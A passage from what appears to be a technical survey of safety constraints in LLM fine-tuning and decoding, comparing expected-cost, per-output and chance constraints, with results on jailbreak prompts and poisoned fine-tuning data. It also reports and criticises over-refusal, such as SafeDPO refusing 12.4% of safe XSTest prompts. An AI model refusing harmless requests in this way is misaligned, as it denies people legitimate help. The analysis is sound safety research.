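The theorem requires that $\lambda$ can grow without limit, but the experiments capped it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B. The cap probably limited $\lambda$ for much of the Alpaca run. Before training, that model's average cost on the test prompts was 6.24, and its average rectified cost must have been at least as high. At that level, $\lambda$ would rise by more than 0.6 per step, reaching the cap from its starting value of 1 within 23 steps.

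Once $\lambda$ stops at the cap, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}[c^+],$$

and the penalty is an average again. It covers only the excess above zero, so safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones, but rarity still offsets severity. An output with a cost of 1,000 that occurs once in a million adds 0.001 to $\mathbb{E}[c^+]$, and so does an output with a cost of 1 that occurs once in a thousand. For Models A and B, rectification changes nothing at all. Harm is never negative, so the rectified means are the same as the ordinary ones, 0.1 for both models, and the capped penalty charges them equally.

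The capped penalty can be partly defended. A policy that could set the probability of every response separately would maximise the capped objective by multiplying each response's reference probability by $\exp\big((r - \lambda_{\max} c^+)/\beta\big)$ and rescaling. Peng and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, so with $\lambda_{\max} = 15$ a cost of just 1 would shrink this multiplier by a factor of $e^{300}$, and both common and rare unsafe responses would have almost no probability.

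A real network cannot set each output's probability independently, and it learns only from the responses it samples. Peng and colleagues used batches of 128 responses. At that size, a one-in-a-thousand output appears in about one batch in eight, so training regularly has a chance to suppress it, while a one-in-a-million output appears in about one batch in 7,800. The objective gives both outputs equal weight, but a training run of ordinary length may never sample the rarer one. In that case, the model can become safer on such outputs only by generalising from milder ones.

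### A fixed penalty on the average

The method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (October 2025), called CS-RLHF, also combines a penalty with a rectifier, but it applies the rectifier after taking the average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d,\; 0\big).$$

In practice there is also a KL penalty. RePO rectifies each response's cost before averaging, whereas CS-RLHF averages first, and the order makes a large difference. If two responses cost −10 and 5 and the limit is zero, RePO's rectified average is 2.5, but the CS-RLHF penalty is zero because the plain average is below the limit. The CS-RLHF paper states that its objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", on the grounds that a limit on each sample would make training brittle. Despite the word "certifiable" in its name, CS-RLHF therefore enforces the expected-cost constraint.

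Its penalty coefficient stays fixed throughout training, which the theory of exact penalties justifies. A penalty is exact if some finite coefficient makes the penalised problem's solution obey the constraint. Suppose the expected cost of some cautious policy is $s$ below the limit, and no policy's objective exceeds that policy's by more than $R$. A policy that exceeds the limit by $v$ can get back to it by handing a share $v/(v+s)$ of its responses to the cautious policy. This lowers the objective by at most $Rv/(v+s)$, which is less than $Rv/s$, and removes a penalty of $\lambda v$. If $\lambda$ is at least $R/s$, the penalty removed is larger than the loss, so the best policy never violates the limit. With $R = 10$ and $s = 0.05$, a coefficient of 200 is enough.

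The same reasoning shows why RePO cannot stop at a finite $\lambda$. Its constraint is $\mathbb{E}[c^+] \le 0$, and no policy has a negative rectified average, so the margin $s$ is zero and $R/s$ has no finite value. Relatedly, Peng and colleagues say that their constraint is unlikely to satisfy Slater's condition and that their $\lambda$ is not a Lagrange multiplier.

The theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses no margin but allows a small violation. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the penalised solution achieves at least as much reward as the constrained optimum and exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. In the proof, the constrained optimum has no penalty, so the penalty on the penalised solution can be no larger than the reward it gains by violating the limit. That gain is at most $R_{\max}$ if rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$. If rewards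 can also be negative, the gain can be twice as large, and the bound should be $2\epsilon$. The theorem applies to the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which PPO is not guaranteed to find, and the experiments used a moderate $\lambda$ chosen by trial instead of the value in the theorem.

The second change in CS-RLHF is a new cost model, which may matter more than the penalty. Bradley–Terry training makes the cost model rank some safe responses as more harmful than others, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives a five-response example in which this puts a safe response above the boundary between safe and unsafe. CS-RLHF instead trains a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so a safe response can no longer offset an unsafe one with a large negative score. By Markov's inequality, if the mean score is at most 0.1, at most 20% of outputs can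 score 0.5 or more. But the score measures the classifier's confidence that a response is unsafe, so a bad joke and a bomb recipe can both score close to 1.

CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF were compared on 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests so that a model will comply. The cost model used to train CS-RLHF classed 106 of the CS-RLHF responses as safe, compared with 22 of the Safe RLHF responses. Human judges found a smaller difference. They preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF on about 59% of 1,172 prompts for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half. CS-RLHF nearly tied with P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO, on harmlessness, with 948 draws. CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these comparisons show little about what the fixed penalty contributed.

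### Giving unsafe responses zero probability

It is also possible to solve the per-output problem directly on paper. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, set the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. The best policy under the KL penalty then has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

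The formula assumes that the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least some $\delta > 0$ on every prompt, which usually holds if a refusal counts as safe. Meeting the constraint also adds only a modest KL penalty. Dropping the unsafe responses and rescaling the rest produces a divergence of at most $\ln(1/\delta)$. If safe responses make up only 1% of the reference model's output, the divergence is 4.6, a penalty of 0.23 points of reward at $\beta = 0.05$.

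SafeDPO aims for this policy without a reward model, a cost model or any sampling during training. It starts from pairs of responses in which annotators have chosen the more helpful response and marked each as safe or unsafe, and edits the pairs before running DPO:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
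- If both are unsafe, the pair is discarded.

An optional margin $\Delta$ widens the gap that training requires between a safe response and an unsafe one, but it matters less than editing the training pairs. Kim and colleagues found that safety was already high at $\Delta = 0$ and stayed high up to 20, while a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness. Merely deleting the pairs with an unsafe winner worked much less well, because it never teaches the model to avoid the unsafe response.

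The edited data contains no information about severity. SafeDPO drops pairs in which both responses are unsafe, so the model never learns that one of them is a thousand times worse. It also learns from a fixed dataset of about 27,000 pairs, so it gets no direct signal about kinds of failure that aren't in the data, which would include Model B's grave outputs if they never appeared among the pairs.

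On the test set, the cost model rated about 97% of SafeDPO's responses as safe, and GPT-4 rated all of them as safe. The cost model's figure ranged from 95.5% to 97.9% across models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Five human annotators, judging responses to 100 questions, gave SafeDPO a lower safety score of 0.943. They gave Safe RLHF 0.932, and the helpfulness scores were 0.499 for SafeDPO and 0.497 for Safe RLHF. The hard constraint did no worse than the averaged one and was much simpler to train, but the annotators saw little difference between the results on this sample.

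### Why training alone cannot exclude an output

The zero in SafeDPO's formula is out of reach for an ordinary language model. The model chooses each token with a softmax, which turns a list of scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax gives every token a positive probability as long as the scores are finite. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string up to the length limit also has a positive probability, unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. If even one possible response to one training prompt is unsafe, no such model is safe every time. RePO's theorem is still true, but the set of policies RePO can select from is empty.

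Kim and colleagues' own analysis shows what a finite penalty can do. If an unsafe response loses $C$ points of reward instead of infinitely many, its probability is never zero, but the total probability of unsafe responses stays below $\epsilon$ once

$$C \;\ge\; r_{\max} - r_{\min} + \beta \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

With a reward range of 10, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a penalty of 11.8 reduces the unsafe share to one in a million, and raising the penalty by another 0.7 reduces it to one in a billion. The difference between almost never and never producing an unsafe output therefore hardly matters for the ideal policy, but it does matter for a trained network, because the formula assumes that training has found the optimum for every prompt.

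Developers can give some outputs a probability of exactly zero by truncating the model's distribution during sampling. Top-$k$ sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%. Both methods remove tokens based on their probability, regardless of their meaning. If Model B's grave outputs come from a compliant opening word that has a probability of 0.00001 on every prompt, truncation would remove them. If they come instead from one prompt in 100,000 on which the harmful answer is the most probable, truncation would keep the harmful answer and might remove the rare refusal.

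### Checking a response while the model writes it

Enforcing a constraint on every output therefore requires checking each output. In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) build this check into generation without changing the model's weights. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget, subtracts each token's safety cost from it, and includes the remaining budget in the state used to choose the next token. If the budget runs out, the response receives an infinite penalty.

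Because the penalty for exhausting the budget is infinite, any policy with a positive probability of exhausting it has an infinite expected penalty. So if the best policy has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability one. This guarantee requires that some policy can stay within the budget and that token costs are never negative. If costs could be negative, a harmless passage could refill the budget after a harmful one.

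The method's theorem guarantees safety almost surely, but the working version makes several approximations. It samples short continuations from the model, gives a large finite penalty to those that have run out of budget or that a small trained network predicts will run out, and continues from the best of the rest. If every continuation fails, it forbids the tokens it has just tried and samples again. With a budget of 10, Ji and colleagues report that 91.04% of responses from the weaker model, Alpaca-7B, stayed within budget, as did all responses from Beaver-7B-v3, the third-round Safe RLHF model.

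This is probably a limit of the search, which did best on a model that was already safe. If nine in ten of a model's responses to a prompt are safe, the chance that ten independent samples are all unsafe is one in ten billion. If only one in ten is safe, the chance is 35%. The search therefore works worst on prompts that usually get unsafe responses, where it is most needed.

A developer could close that gap by returning a fixed refusal whenever the search fails. Every output's cost score would then meet the limit, but even a flawless filter would let through unsafe responses that the cost model scores as safe. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, human experts reviewed the responses that the new cost model had classified as safe, and judged 72 of 786 Safe RLHF responses and 56 of 898 CS-RLHF responses to be unsafe.

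A hard budget also doesn't reward a model for staying further below the limit. Ji and colleagues found that InferenceGuard's highest cumulative cost was just under the budget, as the theory predicts. This is fine if the budget marks a real boundary between safe and unsafe responses. But if the cost model tends to underrate some kind of harm, the responses closest to the limit are the most likely to actually exceed it.

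### Prompts that users choose

All the limits so far hold for prompts from $D$. Users can type other prompts, and those who want harmful output look for prompts that produce it. In the first section's example, one prompt in 50 always gets a response with a cost of 5 and all other responses cost 0, so the mean is 0.1. If users share the prompts that get the costly response, and these become one prompt in five, the mean rises to 1 even though the model hasn't changed.

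Robust optimisation handles this by requiring the constraint to hold for every distribution in a set $\mathcal{U}$, which amounts to requiring it for the worst one. The result depends heavily on the choice of set:

- If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only $D$, this is the ordinary expected-cost constraint.
- If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution that makes no prompt more than ten times as common as under $D$, the worst case in the example is a mean of 1. CVaR amounts to the same kind of reweighting applied to individual outputs.
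- If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution over some list of prompts, the worst case puts all its weight on the worst prompt. The constraint then says that each prompt on the list must be safe on average.

The last case connects the first and third demands in the table at the start of this section. It also shows that when the maximum in robust optimisation is still taken over a mean, a model may occasionally give an unsafe response even to the worst prompt, if its other responses to that prompt are safe enough. To exclude this, the developer has to put a stricter measure inside the maximum, such as the rectified cost.

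Reweighting $D$ also cannot account for a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet, because a prompt with zero probability under $D$ still has zero probability when multiplied by ten. A set that includes new prompts is far too large to search exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ prompts of 20 tokens. In practice, training alternates between looking for prompts that raise the cost and updating the model to handle them. Dai and colleagues did a rough version of this by hand when they attacked their model between rounds. Such a search shows only that the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst prompt it finds.

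The theory is more developed than its application to language models. Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning Without Strong Duality*, study agents that must meet a safety constraint under every environment in an uncertainty set. In a grid world, a small artificial environment of squares, the robust method stayed safe, while an ordinarily trained agent could violate the constraint in the worst case. They prove that the method converges to a nearly optimal safe policy, and that its rate matches the best known lower bound when the uncertainty set is suitably small. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, the uncertain environment is the source of prompts, and it is hard to argue that the set of prompts people might type is small.

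None of the language-model methods above has a guarantee for this setting. The InferenceGuard paper leaves jailbreaks to future work, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges that its models may become unsafe as attacks evolve. That paper's cost model classed 786 of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses (79%) as safe on randomly chosen test prompts, but only 22 of 120 responses from the same model (18%) on jailbreaks.

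### Refusals and limits that nothing can meet

The first drawback of a hard limit is that models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, includes questions such as how to kill someone in a video game. SafeDPO gave no unsafe responses to the unsafe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave unsafe responses to 15.5% of them. But SafeDPO refused, fully or in part, 31 of the safe prompts (12.4%), compared with 8 (3.2%) for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO's clean score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that gave unsafe responses to 1% of such prompts would still have a 13% chance of giving none in 200.

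Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the hard constraint. An expected-cost limit can allow a slightly risky answer to an ambiguous question, whereas a per-output limit cannot. A per-output limit also makes errors in the cost model more serious. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives the example of a novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock. The response said that the character would need a lockpick and should otherwise call a locksmith, and Safe RLHF's cost model rated it unsafe. Such an error uses up a little of the allowance under an average limit, but it rules the response out under a per-output limit.

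Other side effects depend on how the method adds up cost. When Ji and colleagues adapted ARGS, an existing decoding method, to penalise safety violations, each additional token was another chance to exceed the budget, so most answers became very short and received low rewards.

A limit can also be impossible to meet if the cost model classes refusals as unsafe. Kim and colleagues assume that every prompt has some safe response, which seems a mild assumption because a model can always refuse. In another example from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, however, a user wants sensitive information from government databases, and the response is a plain refusal that calls social engineering dangerous and unethical. Safe RLHF's cost model classed the refusal as unsafe. If a cost model misclassifies most refusals on a topic in this way, the reference model may produce almost no responses that pass, so training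 under a hard constraint would have almost none to reinforce.

Worst-case limits also create conflicts between users. The same request may come from a novelist or a burglar, and a limit that has to hold for both must restrict the novelist as tightly as the burglar. CS-RLHF explicitly takes this approach, labelling any response with potentially dangerous information as unsafe regardless of the user's stated intent. A developer can ensure the limit can always be met by exempting one fixed refusal from scoring. The model then gives that refusal to every request it cannot answer within the limit, including harmless ones.

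## Chance constraints on how often outputs are too harmful

A limit on every output fails as soon as one possible response is unsafe. A chance constraint is more forgiving, because it lets a share $\alpha$ of outputs exceed the severity threshold $\tau$:

$$P(C_\pi > \tau) \le \alpha.$$

With $\tau = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, at most one output in a thousand may have a cost above zero. Each output either counts as a violation or doesn't, so an emphatic refusal counts the same as a mild one, and safety compensation cannot occur.

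The tail fraction is the share of outputs that are too harmful. The probability in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* is instead the risk that training returns a model whose mean cost is over the limit.

The share also depends on what counts as one output. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) counts a trajectory as safe only if every step is safe, because a single collision is unacceptable in applications such as self-driving cars. The equivalent for a chatbot is a whole conversation. Suppose at most 1% of 20-turn conversations may contain a violation. Limiting violations to 0.05% of turns is enough, because $20 \times 0.05\% = 1\%$, but it can be stricter than necessary. If 1% of conversations have a violation on every turn and the rest have none, 1% of turns are violations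 and the limit on conversations still holds.

### Why a count of violations gives no gradient

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by following gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change some quantity. Entesari and Fazlyab wanted to limit how many of a fixed set of safe answers become much less probable during fine-tuning. If $Z_i(\theta)$ is the degradation of answer $i$ when the weights are $\theta$, the share of violations among $n$ answers is

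$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{Z_i(\theta) > \tau\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and one answer has a degradation of 0.5. A small change in the weights might lower that to 0.49, which is an improvement, but the answer is still a violation and the count stays the same. The gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere. At the exact point where an answer crosses $\tau$, the count jumps and has no gradient at all.

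This problem goes away if training samples new responses, as Safe RLHF does. The cost of a given response is then fixed, and the weights affect only its probability. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the probability of a violation as the mean of a cost that is always 0 or 1, which brings it within reach of methods for mean costs. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, the gradient is

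$$\nabla_\theta P(C > \tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{c(x,y) > \tau\}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Only the log-probability of the output has to be differentiable. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a gradient formula of this kind for agents that act over many steps, and Chen and colleagues give a version with less sampling noise. A developer could therefore add a chance constraint to Safe RLHF by replacing each cost score with 1 if the output is too harmful and 0 otherwise, then limiting the mean to $\alpha$, the highest allowed probability of such an output.

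Small values of $\alpha$ still make training difficult, because most batches then contain no violations to learn from. When a violation appears, it has the same weight in the gradient whether its cost is slightly or far above $\tau$.

### Replacing the indicator with an upper bound

For stored answers, the usual solution is to replace the indicator with a function that is never below it and has a useful slope. If the average of this function is at most $\alpha$, the share of violations is too. The replacement is conservative because it may reject models that satisfy the chance constraint but never accepts one that violates it on the same data.

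Nemirovski and Shapiro use convex functions $\psi$ that are never negative, never decrease, equal 1 at zero and exceed 1 above it. For any slope $\beta > 0$,

$$P(Z > \tau) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\psi\big(\beta(Z - \tau)\big)\big].$$

This $\beta$ sets how sharply the bound rises near the threshold and is unrelated to the KL coefficient in earlier sections. The table compares two common choices of $\psi$, the ramp $\max(1+z, 0)$ and the exponential $e^z$.

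| $z = \beta(Z-\tau)$ | Indicator | Ramp | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 148 |

No other function of this kind gives a tighter bound than the ramp. A convex function never drops below its tangent, so if $\psi$ has slope $a$ at zero, it is at least $1 + az$ everywhere. Since $\psi$ is also never negative, it is at least $\max(1+az, 0)$, which is a ramp with slope $a$. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of the field, also lists a squared ramp and ranks the plain ramp as the least conservative. With the slope that gives the tightest bound, the ramp bound becomes a limit on CVaR.

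As the lower rows of the table show, any convex bound keeps growing as violations get worse, while the indicator never exceeds 1. A constraint that uses such a bound therefore depends on how far harm exceeds $\tau$, unlike the original chance constraint. An S-shaped curve would follow the indicator more closely, but it would be nearly flat far above the threshold, so the worst violations would have almost no effect on the gradient.

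### Entropic risk

The exponential bound leads to a risk measure that economists and mathematicians already used. The constraint is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\beta(Z_i - \tau)} \le \alpha.$$

Multiplying both sides by $e^{\beta\tau}$, taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\beta Z_i}\Big) \;\le\; \tau - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

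The left-hand side is the entropic risk of $Z$. It is close to the mean when $\beta$ is small and approaches the maximum as $\beta$ grows. In between, it gives large values far more weight than the mean does. Models A and B both have a mean harm of 0.1, but at $\beta = 0.01$ the entropic risk is 0.105 for A and about 8,850 for B.

The right-hand side can be a very strict limit. It is about −0.2 with $\tau = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 10$, the values that Entesari and Fazlyab use with the ramp. An unchanged model has zero degradation on every answer, so its entropic risk is zero, which is above the limit. It would pass only if the slope $\beta$ were about 30 or more. The ramp doesn't have this problem, because at these settings it is zero for an answer that hasn't degraded.

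Choosing the most favourable $\beta$ for the exponential gives a limit on entropic value at risk. *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (2020) notes that this quantity is never below CVaR, so the exponential is still more conservative than the ramp.

An old experiment by Nemirovski and Shapiro illustrates how much this conservatism can reduce profit. They used the exponential bound to choose a portfolio from 65 simulated assets, maximising the profit it would reach with at least 95% probability. The chosen portfolio fell short of that profit in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations, well below the 5% allowed. They then solved the problem again as if 30% were allowed. The new portfolio fell short 4.3% of the time, still within the real limit, and its target profit rose from 5.9% to 6.9%. A developer could loosen a bound in the same way and check the result by sampling,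 provided $\alpha$ is large enough to measure that way.

### Protecting safe answers during fine-tuning

In September 2026, Entesari and Fazlyab applied these ideas to language models that developers fine-tune for a new task on data that includes harmful examples.

They took 5,000 pairs of prompts and responses labelled safe from the BeaverTails dataset. For a prompt $\tilde{x}_i$ with safe response $\tilde{y}_i$, the degradation is

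$$Z_i(\theta) = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i) - \ln \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i),$$

where the reference model is the model just before the new task. A degradation of 0.1 means that the response is now about 10% less probable than it was. By this definition the logarithms add up over tokens, so a 100-token response uses up a budget of 0.1 if each of its tokens becomes only 0.1% less probable.

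Let $g(\theta)$ be the average of the ramp over the safety examples, minus $\alpha$. The constraint is then $g(\theta) \le 0$. Ordinary fine-tuning would move the weights along $-\nabla L$, the direction in which the task loss $L$ falls fastest. Entesari and Fazlyab correct this direction whenever it would raise $g$ too quickly:

1. The algorithm draws ten task examples and ten safety examples, and uses them to estimate $\nabla L$, $g$ and $\nabla g$.
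2. It checks whether the ordinary direction would raise $g$ faster than $-\kappa g$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Below the limit, $g$ may rise a little. At the limit it may not rise, and above the limit it has to fall.
3. If the ordinary direction passes, the algorithm uses it unchanged.
4. If not, the algorithm subtracts just enough of $\nabla g$ for the direction to pass.

The corrected direction has an explicit formula:

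$$d^* = -\nabla L - \lambda^* \nabla g, \qquad \lambda^* = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\kappa g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right).$$

The corrected direction is the permitted direction closest to the ordinary one. Suppose a model has only two weights, the ordinary direction is $(3, 1)$, $\nabla g$ is $(1, 0)$ and $g$ may rise at a rate of at most 1. The ordinary direction would raise $g$ at a rate of 3, so the formula gives $\lambda^* = 2$ and a corrected direction of $(1, 1)$. The correction slows the first weight's movement, which damages safety, and leaves the second weight's movement unchanged.

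The multiplier in Safe RLHF builds up over many steps in response to past violations, whereas $\lambda^*$ comes entirely from the current gradients. Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to 1 divided by the learning rate, which makes the linear prediction of $g$ after each step at most zero. Whenever $g$ is over the limit, the next step is therefore meant to bring it back. This prediction applies to plain gradient steps, but the experiments list AdamW as the optimiser. AdamW rescales the movement of each weight, so the actual steps may not follow the prediction closely.

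The larger problem is that the guarantee requires exact values of $g$ and $\nabla g$, but the algorithm uses noisy estimates of both from ten safety examples. If 5% of examples are violations, about 60% of batches of ten contain none, and the rest have a violation rate of at least 10%.

Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer $b$ to the estimate of $g$ to leave room for error, but report no value for it. Adding $b$ is the same as reducing $\alpha$ to $\alpha - b$, and since the ramp is never negative, the buffer has to be smaller than $\alpha$. For a true violation rate of 5%, the standard error of the rate in a batch of ten is about 7 percentage points, so no buffer below 5% could reliably cover it.

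### Results on poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab used three models, Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained each on the 5,000 safe pairs, then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) or solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). Half of the 1,000 examples for each task were harmful prompts with harmful answers. They ran every combination with three random seeds and compared their method with seven other defences.

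The harm rate is the share of sampled responses to 700 new harmful prompts that a moderation classifier gave a harm probability above 0.4. The table shows this rate, with a percentile of the harm probability in parentheses, for ordinary fine-tuning, the chance-constrained method and the two strongest alternatives, SafeLoRA and AsFT. The percentile is the 90th for the Qwen models and the 50th (the median) for Llama, because Llama's higher percentiles were close to 1 under every defence. SafeLoRA projects the finished weight changes onto directions associated with safety. During training, AsFT penalises weight changes that depart from such a direction.

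| Model | Task | No defence | SafeLoRA | AsFT | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | SST-2 | 54.6% (0.890) | 36.3% (0.721) | 37.1% (0.774) | 34.0% (0.726) |
| | AG News | 54.5% (0.901) | 35.8% (0.726) | 37.4% (0.792) | 34.0% (0.732) |
| | GSM8K | 63.7% (0.945) | 35.8% (0.720) | 34.8% (0.737) | 36.0% (0.780) |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | SST-2 | 67.0% (0.898) | 53.1% (0.771) | 52.9% (0.800) | 53.9% (0.836) |
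| | AG News | 67.2% (0.885) | 50.9% (0.777) | 54.7% (0.811) | 53.6% (0.822) |
| | GSM8K | 68.1% (0.947) | 50.1% (0.760) | 52.9% (0.801) | 54.8% (0.857) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SST-2 | 91.0% (0.913) | 79.4% (0.797) | 80.0% (0.777) | 77.6% (0.785) |
| | AG News | 91.5% (0.914) | 79.0% (0.792) | 80.1% (0.800) | 78.5% (0.794) |
| | GSM8K | 89.4% (0.888) | 77.8% (0.777) | 79.6% (0.766) | 79.4% (0.796) |

The chance-constrained method had the lowest harm rate in four of the nine cases. Either SafeLoRA or AsFT did better on the percentile in all nine, even though Entesari and Fazlyab say their method is built to control the percentiles. Several of these gaps are smaller than the variation between seeds, but SafeLoRA was clearly ahead on Qwen-3.5-9B. These results don't fit well with the abstract's claim that the method "consistently outperforms the baselines".

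The better argument for the method is that it learned more of the new task at a similar level of harm. Its accuracy on the maths problems was 26.7%, 32.5% and 26.8% on the three models, in the order of the table, compared with 13.5%, 25.8% and 17.3% for SafeLoRA and 13.8%, 23.5% and 20.5% for AsFT. These figures are rough because the test had 200 questions and the chance-constrained method's accuracy on Qwen-3.5-4B had a standard deviation of 11 points across seeds.

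When the share of poisoned data grew from 5% to 50%, the method's harm rate on Qwen-3.5-4B and SST-2 rose only from 31.1% to 34.0%, while the undefended model's rose from 42.5% to 54.6%. Each training step took about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

### What the constraint enforced

The main experiments used $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. With these numbers the ramp simplifies:

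$$\max\big(1 + 10(Z - 0.1),\, 0\big) = \max(10Z,\, 0) = 10\max(Z, 0).$$

Requiring its average to be at most 0.05 is therefore the same as requiring

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(Z_i, 0) \le 0.005.$$

The experiments limit the average degradation to 0.005, with negative values first set to zero, as RePO does with costs. This limit implies the chance constraint, because by Markov's inequality the share of examples with a degradation above 0.1 is at most $0.005/0.1$, or 5%. Entesari and Fazlyab show that a mean limit can permit frequent violations, but their proposition applies only to limits looser than $\alpha\tau$, which is exactly 0.005 here.

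The average limit is much stricter than the chance constraint. It allows 5% of examples to reach the threshold only if they barely reach it and nothing else degrades. If the failing examples each degrade by 1, at most 0.5% can fail. A model also violates the limit if every example degrades by 0.006, even though none is near the threshold. When $\beta = 1/\tau$, the limit depends only on the product $\alpha\tau$, so allowing 5% of examples to degrade by more than 0.1 gives the same constraint as allowing 10% to degrade by more than 0.05.

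Under the same simplification, an unchanged model already violates the ramp constraint when $\beta = 10$ and $\tau$ is 0.05 or below, or when $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, so training has to make the safe answers more probable than they were at the start. In the paper's tests on Qwen-3.5-4B and SST-2, these stricter settings produced harm rates between 30.3% and 32.3%, against 32.0% for the standard setting in the same series. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 had no consistent effect either, with harm rates between 30.0% and 32.0%. Entesari and Fazlyab take these results as evidence that the method is robust. The results also suggest that $\alpha$ has little effect on how often the model gives harmful answers.

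That would not be surprising, because $\alpha$ limits the loss of probability on stored answers. An $\alpha$ of 5% is compatible with a harm rate of 34% on Qwen-3.5-4B, whose harm rate was already 35% before it saw any poisoned data. Training on the safe pairs had raised the starting harm rate of the other two models, from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama. A constraint measured against these reference models preserves whatever safety they have, and Llama had little.

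Even if the probability of one answer is perfectly preserved, the model's other responses can still change a lot. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Nearly all of the probability belongs to other responses, and the constraint does not directly limit how harmful those are. The method relies on the probabilities of similar responses rising and falling together.

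An experiment in the appendix suggests that they don't always do so. Entesari and Fazlyab replaced the first stage of training with that of another defence, Antibody, which lowered the harm rate of Qwen-3.5-4B to 20.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on the poisoned tasks with their own method, and the harm rate rose to between 34.7% and 37.8%. They acknowledge that the probability of the stored answers doesn't fully capture the extra safety, and that they had not adjusted $\tau$ for the new reference model. They don't report how many of the stored answers ended up above the threshold, so it is unclear whether the constraint failed or held without protecting the model. In their limitations section, they propose constraining a score of the model's own responses instead.

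None of the experiments compares the chance constraint with an average constraint while holding everything else equal. The closest is an appendix that compares the original algorithm with a primal-dual method, which uses a multiplier, on the same chance-constrained problem. The original algorithm had a lower harm rate on AG News (32.4% against 34.6%) and GSM8K (30.3% against 38.0%), and a slightly higher one on SST-2 (31.7% against 31.1%). Because both algorithms use the chance constraint, these results don't show whether it works better than an average constraint. A direct test would keep the gradient correction and change only the quantity it limits, for example to the ordinary mean of $Z$. Without such a test, the paper's claim that chance constraints protect safety better than averages rests mainly on theory.

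### Harm beyond the threshold

A chance constraint applied directly to harm ignores how far an output exceeds the threshold, as the two invented models show. Suppose the threshold is $\tau = 5$ and at most one output in a thousand may exceed it, so $\alpha = 0.001$. One in 100 of Model A's outputs does 10 units of harm, so A exceeds the allowance tenfold and fails, even though these outputs only waste people's afternoons. Model B passes by a wide margin because only one in 100,000 of its outputs is harmful at all, even though those outputs help with something gravely harmful.

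A chance constraint does not limit mean harm, because an output that exceeds $\tau$ counts as one violation no matter how harmful it is. If each of B's failures did 10 million units of harm instead of 10,000, its mean harm would rise from 0.1 to 100, but B would still pass by the same margin.
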